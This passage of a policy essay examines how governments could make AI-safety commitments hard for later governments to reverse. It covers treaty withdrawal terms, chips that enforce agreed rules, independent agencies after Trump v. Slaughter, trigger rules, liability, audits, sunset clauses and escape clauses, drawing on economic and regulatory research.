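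The notice period affects how much a single election can change. Members of the Paris Agreement could not give notice of withdrawal for its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden reversed the withdrawal within four months. The delay kept the country in the agreement for almost all of Trump's term, though his administration had stopped trying to meet its emission target. Under Finke's terms, the country would be out by late May if a president gave notice on inauguration day.

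Finke chose a notice period of four months so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building a large data centre. The fastest one so far took about that long to build. A longer notice period protects better against a change of government but leaves members more exposed to outsiders. One solution might be to require a year's notice unless inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building such a data centre, in which case members could leave quickly.

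Automatic penalties can also make an agreement less reliant on the next government. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the Iran deal. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not protect Iran with its veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But the snapback could penalize only Iran. When the United States left in 2018, no comparable penalty followed, and Iran's main remedy was to exceed the deal's nuclear limits, which it began to do in 2019.

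A penalty on the United States would have to take away something it values. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. A new president would inherit this arrangement whether or not he supported the agreement. However, to deter a breach, the chips would have to be worth more than the United States would gain from one. That gain could grow as AI improved, and the chips could become outdated. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today.

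The limits could also be built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware controls, describe chips with an added processor that enforces agreed rules. Two rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. A new government that wanted to lift the limits would then have to tamper with the chips or secretly obtain others, because signing an order would not be enough. Inspectors could test a random sample of new chips, and Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in a thousand would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Chips already in use would need separate controls, and no chip of this design is yet trusted by both the United States and China.

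Fewer governments may be willing to join an agreement that is harder to leave. Finke expects countries to want a way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and he thinks they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A senator who would approve a five-year cap with an exit clause might reject the same cap if the next president had no practical way to lift it.

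## Institutions that make commitments harder to break

Domestic institutions can also make a commitment harder to break. A government can give the decision to someone else, let private citizens enforce the rule, or arrange for a restriction to take effect unless someone stops it. However, someone can always undo these arrangements, and they tend to block good reversals as well as bad ones.

| Device | Who can still undo it | Example in AI law | Example proposed |
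|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | The president, by dismissing its members; the legislature, by changing its powers | The EU's AI Office comes closest, but it is part of the Commission | The agency in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Trigger rule | The legislature, or whoever does the measuring | Duties that begin at 10²⁵ training operations in the EU | Shutdown orders after an incident, under the AI Kill Switch Act |
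| Private lawsuits | The legislature, by granting immunity | The EU's 2024 directive on defective products | The AI liability directive, since withdrawn |
| Outside audits | The legislature, or a regulator that tolerates lenient auditors | New York City's audits of hiring software | Yearly audits under the FRONTIER Act |
| Licensed private regulators | The government that issues the licences | Private certifiers for some high-risk systems in the EU | California's SB 813, as introduced |
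| Sunset clause | Nobody needs to act, because the law expires | Utah's AI Policy Act | The three-year limit on preemption in the June 2026 House draft |

### Appointing somebody stricter

In the enforce-or-waive game, enforcing was worth 1 to the government and waiving 2, so it waived. Suppose the government instead appoints an agency head who values enforcement by 1.5 more than it does, and lets her decide. Enforcing is worth 2.5 to her and waiving is still worth 2, so she enforces, and the developer complies, as the government wanted.

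Kenneth Rogoff worked out this idea for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government that wants output above its normal level is tempted to create surprise inflation. People expect this, so the country gets inflation without the extra output. In a textbook version of the model, let a be the weight policymakers put on output relative to inflation, and k the amount by which they want output to exceed its normal level. Average inflation is then a · k, and a bad shock of size e lowers output by e/(1 + a).

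If k is 2 and a is 1, inflation averages 2%, and a shock of 4 lowers output by 2. A stricter banker with a = 0.25 lowers average inflation to 0.5%, but the same shock lowers output by 3.2. Rogoff concluded that a government should appoint a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does but still cares about output.

Giandomenico Majone extended the argument to regulators in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). A government that delegates to save time should choose an official who shares its aims. If it delegates to become more credible, it should choose one with different aims and not interfere in her decisions, because an official who does whatever the minister wants does not make the minister's promise more credible.

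Governments seem to have accepted this reasoning. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) found that independent regulators were rare in Europe in the early 1980s and common by the end of the century. Governments created them partly to reassure investors in privatised utilities and partly because they feared their successors would undo their policies.

Whether independence works is harder to establish. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Adam Posen objected that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation could have produced both the independence and the low inflation. An AI agency might likewise look effective only because voters in its country already insist on safety. Its performance would also be harder to judge than a central bank's, because AI risk has no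 published monthly measure as inflation does.

### Procedures that protect the original bargain

The legislators who pass a law cannot permanently supervise the agency that enforces it, and some will lose their seats. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators instead control the agency through rules on who must receive notice of a change, what evidence the agency needs and who may sue. These rules let the groups that won the original bargain defend it after its sponsors have left office.

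An AI law could require the agency to publish any proposed waiver, wait 60 days for comments and justify its decision with test results. A president who wanted the waiver could still get it, but it would take longer, and a court would check the agency's reasons.

Courts can make it harder for a government to abandon a safety rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in American cars, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that it had not given adequate reasons. Insurers had brought the case because they paid for the crashes. An AI safety rule might have no such defender, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and someone worried about a future accident may struggle to show one.

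Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, explain why procedural constraints work better in the United States than in Britain. American presidents seldom control Congress, so they cannot easily rewrite the procedures that constrain them. A British government with a majority can change the procedure along with the rule. It can also reorganise the regulator, as Labour did when it merged the electricity and gas regulators over the electricity regulator's objections.

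### Telecommunications in five countries

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company faces the same danger as the owner of a new data centre. Once the company has laid its cables, a government can win votes by forcing prices down, and the company will keep operating as long as it covers its running costs. A company that expects this will not lay the cables.

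Levy and Spiller found that very different procedures could work, as long as they restrained arbitrary action by officials. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not happen. Even countries with unpromising institutions could make credible commitments, but some needed inflexible rules to do so, and in some cases public ownership was the only feasible choice.

Britain relied on licences, which its courts treat as contracts that ministers cannot change alone. In *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) thought the licences protected investors when officials changed, but less reliably when there was a lasting change of government. In Argentina, according to Spiller and Tommasi, the government raised telephone prices far above international levels before selling the telephone companies. It later broke its promise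 to index those prices, but the companies stayed profitable because prices had started so high.

Jamaica chose a rigid commitment, issuing licences in 1988 that ran for 25 years and guaranteed the company an after-tax return of 17.5–20% on equity (Stirton and Lodge 2002, *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy*). Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defended this much-criticised arrangement as a second-best solution given the country's institutions, and noted that service had improved greatly.

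By the late 1990s, new technology let Jamaicans make international calls over the internet without using the company's network. The government licensed five satellite operators in 1998, and its attorney general argued in court that granting the original licences had been unconstitutional. Stirton and Lodge see these moves as pressure on the company to renegotiate, which it did. The rigid licences had attracted investment for about ten years but did not last the full 25.

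Under Spiller and Tommasi's test, rigid rules are worthwhile when disagreement among politicians is greater than fluctuations in technology and the economy. In AI policy, both the disagreement and the technical change are large. A legislature could therefore write into statute the duties least likely to become outdated, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and leave technical definitions to an agency.

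A more basic limit of the comparison with AI is that safety rules burden the company, so somebody else has to defend them. Telephone companies went to court themselves when a government threatened the licences that protected them.

### Agency independence after Trump v. Slaughter

For 91 years, American law let Congress protect the members of some agencies from dismissal, but the Supreme Court ended most of that protection on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, six to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the reasoning probably applies to any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies. Dozens of agencies have similar protections.

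The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition, so Congress probably can't give its members the same protection.

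This weakens Rogoff's remedy. A president can appoint a strict agency head, but she knows the next president can dismiss her. The ruling does not affect the FRONTIER Act, because the Act gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president could always dismiss. It matters more for proposals to create a new agency, such as Sanders and Casar's bill. It does not affect state agencies because they depend on state constitutions.

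According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority of votes, before it acts. Congress can also take powers back, though Justice Neil Gorsuch expects that a president would veto such a law.

Voting rules work badly if the president can remove commissioners and leave their seats empty. *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission had only two members, both Republicans, after Trump dismissed both Democrats in March 2025. The effect on AI safety of a commission with too few members to act depends on the approval rule. If developers need the commission's approval before releasing a model, they can't release any, but if they may release models unless it objects, it can't stop them.

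The EU has more protection of this kind. National governments may not instruct members of the Commission, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission also negotiates with the United States over trade, so its AI Office is not insulated from foreign policy.

### Trigger rules

Supporters of a restriction usually have to find a majority after a danger appears. A trigger rule lets them do this beforehand, so opponents later need a majority to stop the restriction from taking effect. If the trigger is in a federal statute, 41 senators can protect it by sustaining a filibuster.

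The EU's AI Act contains a trigger of this sort. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses large-scale risks, so the developer has to notify the Commission and take on heavier duties. California's SB 53 also makes large developers describe the capability thresholds they use to judge catastrophic risk, but the companies choose the thresholds. Neither law automatically halts a model. The FRONTIER Act would make suspension optional, so the government would still be tempted to waive it.

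American budget law suggests that a legislature can abandon an automatic rule in the very situation the rule was designed for. In 1985 Congress set yearly limits on the deficit, with automatic spending cuts if the government exceeded them. It relaxed the limits in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when very large cuts were due. The system may still have restrained spending until then.

Testing errors would add to the pressure, because developers would soon have a list of mistaken restrictions to show Congress. If 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones will flag 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones. About 70% of the restrictions would then fall on models that didn't need them.

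Computing thresholds lead to fewer disputes about measurement but become outdated quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many existing thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. It favors regulating the company rather than the model. A trigger based on incidents avoids the problem of outdated thresholds, but it takes effect only after something has gone wrong and somebody has reported it.

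Who declares that the condition has been met matters as much as the condition itself. The Supreme Court struck down part of the 1985 budget law because that part gave this power to an official whom Congress could remove. After *Slaughter*, an official who can order developers to stop would probably have to answer to the president.

### Liability enforced by private lawsuits

Liability puts part of the enforcement beyond the government's control, because a president can tell an agency to drop a case but can't tell the family of someone killed in an accident to drop theirs. Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI companies. The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law. By contrast, only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53.

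Legislatures can still take away the right to sue. American cities began suing gun makers in 1998, and in 2005 Congress barred most such suits and ordered courts to dismiss those already under way. A large AI industry could seek the same protection.

Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $200 million, so it will not spend more than that to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect developers, and perhaps to defend safety rules in court, as they did for airbags.

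### Mandatory audits and licensed private regulators

An outside audit makes a waiver more embarrassing, because a minister can't later claim that nobody knew about the danger. The audit protects a commitment only if the auditor is willing to report bad news.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to undergo pollution audits but chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI law that copied this method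 would need a fund and a pool of qualified auditors, but few people outside the AI laboratories can yet test an advanced model.

New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law may not have applied to many of the others, but outsiders couldn't tell because employers decide whether their own software is covered. Frontier developers are fewer and easier to identify, so it should be easier to tell which of them a law covers.

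*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) goes further and proposes an industry of private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents, and license private bodies that showed they could achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of them. Hadfield and Clark (who works at Anthropic) expect competition to produce better supervision methods than a ministry could. Ball's version is voluntary and, like SB 813, would reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits, in this case over customers' misuse of their models.

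Private regulators could make a rule harder to reverse, because they would lose their business if the government abolished the rule. The government could still weaken the outcomes it required or license competitors that were more lenient. A later law that reduced liability would also remove the reason to join Ball's scheme.

Europe's experience with private certifiers is mixed at best. TÜV Rheinland, a German company authorised to certify medical products, approved the quality system of a French manufacturer that turned out to be filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU will use the same kind of certifier for some high-risk AI systems. Because a company chooses and pays its certifier, the problem found in Gujarat could recur unless governments check the certifiers' work.

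### Sunset and sunrise clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. Five certain years of a rule can give developers more reason to comply than a permanent rule that might be repealed. With the earlier figures (a yearly penalty of 10 and d = 0.9), five certain years make compliance worth about 41, while a permanent rule with a 25% chance of repeal each year makes it worth about 31. Only the sunset law would therefore justify the compliance investment of 40. This holds only if the legislature can resist repealing the law early, which a sunset clause may make easier because opponents can wait for the law to expire.

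Whether a law survives its expiry date depends on who wants it renewed. Congress let the American ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, after ten years, but in 2006 it made permanent most of the temporary surveillance powers it had adopted in 2001. Government agencies had come to rely on those powers, while gun makers had strong reasons to oppose the ban. A limit on AI training looks more like the weapons ban. Utah has extended its AI Policy Act past its original 2025 expiry date, but that law mainly requires businesses to disclose their use of AI.

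Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, favours sunsets for AI laws because they remove outdated rules. He accepts that a vague review clause can leave companies unsure whether to prepare, and suggests written criteria and independent evaluators. He also proposes sunrise clauses, under which a law starts only once the regulator shows it can enforce it. California's privacy agency, for example, missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court delayed enforcement. However, a government that dislikes a law with a sunrise clause could keep it from starting by not hiring staff for the regulator. European legislators avoided this problem in 2026 by fixing dates for the rules on high-risk AI.

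### Overriding a rule at a known price

Rogoff's strict banker responds badly to large shocks. In Lohmann's (1992) *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, the government can dismiss the banker but loses something by doing so. In ordinary times, that loss outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can keep inflation low. When an extreme shock makes dismissal worthwhile, the banker yields to avoid it. The government gets strict policy in normal years and flexible policy in a crisis, and may never have to dismiss the banker.

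New Zealand's 1989 central bank law worked similarly. Ministers could set aside the goal of stable prices only by issuing a public order that lasted up to a year. No government appears to have done so.

Suppose a law forbids the release of any AI model that fails a fixed test. The numbers in this example are invented. In a normal year the test is sound, and waiving it leaves the public 10 worse off but gains the government 4 in support from developers and their customers. If the technology has changed, the test blocks safe and useful models, so keeping it leaves the public 30 worse off, and waiving it gains the government 12. An escape clause lets the government override the test through a procedure that reduces its support by 8 and leaves the public 2 worse off. The table shows the public's expected loss.

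| Chance that the technology has changed | Rigid rule | Government free to waive | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 12 | 6 | 0.8 |

A government that is free to grant waivers always does so, which does harm in normal years. A rigid rule prevents this but does harm when the test is out of date, so it is better than free waivers only if the chance of that is below 25%. The escape clause does best because its penalty of 8 is more than the government gains from an unjustified waiver (4) but less than it gains from a justified one (12).

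That result depends on the government gaining more from justified waivers than from unjustified ones. If hospitals and banks rely so heavily on a dangerous model that the government gains 13 from an unjustified waiver, no single approval requirement will allow justified waivers and block unjustified ones. The requirement would then have to depend on evidence. For instance, a waiver could need only a minister's signature if independent auditors agreed that the test was out of date, and a vote in the legislature if they did not.

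The AI Act already has a modest escape clause. For exceptional reasons such as public security, a national authority may allow a high-risk system into use before the required assessment is complete. The authority has to inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

A legislature can also bypass its own escape clause. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the Endangered Species Act protected a small fish there. Congress then created a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt projects from the act. The committee refused to exempt the dam, so in 1979 Congress exempted it in a spending bill.

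Strong commitments work because breaking one would hurt the government that made it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that policymakers hold back from strong commitments for the same reason. An escape clause might therefore persuade a cautious legislature to adopt a rule it would otherwise reject.

### Capture and the case against a central regulator

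George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. It is easy to imagine this happening with AI, since a regulator would recruit from the companies it supervises and need their help to understand their models. Making the regulator independent could make the problem worse, because voters who notice it can't replace the officials responsible. Callander, who favours delegating early, thinks politicians are the greater danger.

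Spiller and Tommasi offer a partial answer to the problem of regulatory capture. A company that captures a regulator may lose control of it to another political faction after the next election, so long-term investors have some reason to want a neutral regulator. Assigning auditors at random and publishing the reasons for waivers would also make capture harder to hide.

Ball objects to a central AI regulator because he expects government rules and standards to adapt too slowly and doubts that any group should have complete control over such a powerful technology. Several private bodies could try different standards at once, so one mistaken standard would not bind the whole industry.

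But developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would authorise and oversee the certifiers. To do that well, it would need much of the expertise that he doubts a central regulator could keep up to date. After *Slaughter*, a federal overseer would also probably answer to the president, so private governance would still be subject to politics. Ball's argument is strongest for technical standards and weaker for emergencies, when somebody has to be able to order every developer to act at once.

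### Binding later majorities

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the *Slaughter* ruling on democratic grounds. He wrote that the president must be able to remove officials who use presidential power, because only then do they remain accountable to him, and he to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling raised the president above the other branches. Both sides could claim to be defending democracy, since voters also elected the Congresses that had protected the commissioners from removal.

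The objection applies to private regulators too. Hadfield and Clark accept that many choices about AI, such as how much risk to take in return for faster innovation, concern values, and that elected governments should make them. Their scheme therefore has governments set the required outcomes and lets private bodies decide only the methods.

Thomas Jefferson took the objection furthest, arguing in a 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation may bind the next and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison answered that regular expiry would make property and contracts insecure, and that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build.

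Most of the devices discussed here bind later majorities only loosely, because a new Congress and president can repeal a trigger, an audit duty or a right to sue by passing an ordinary law. The filibuster, however, can stop an elected majority from doing so. Supporters of early restrictions argue that inaction can bind future voters more tightly, since a later majority can't undo a catastrophe or, if Callander is right, easily restrain an industry that has grown powerful. This argument is weaker for a ban on training, because a ban would also impose losses that nobody could later reverse, such as treatments that arrived too late for some patients.
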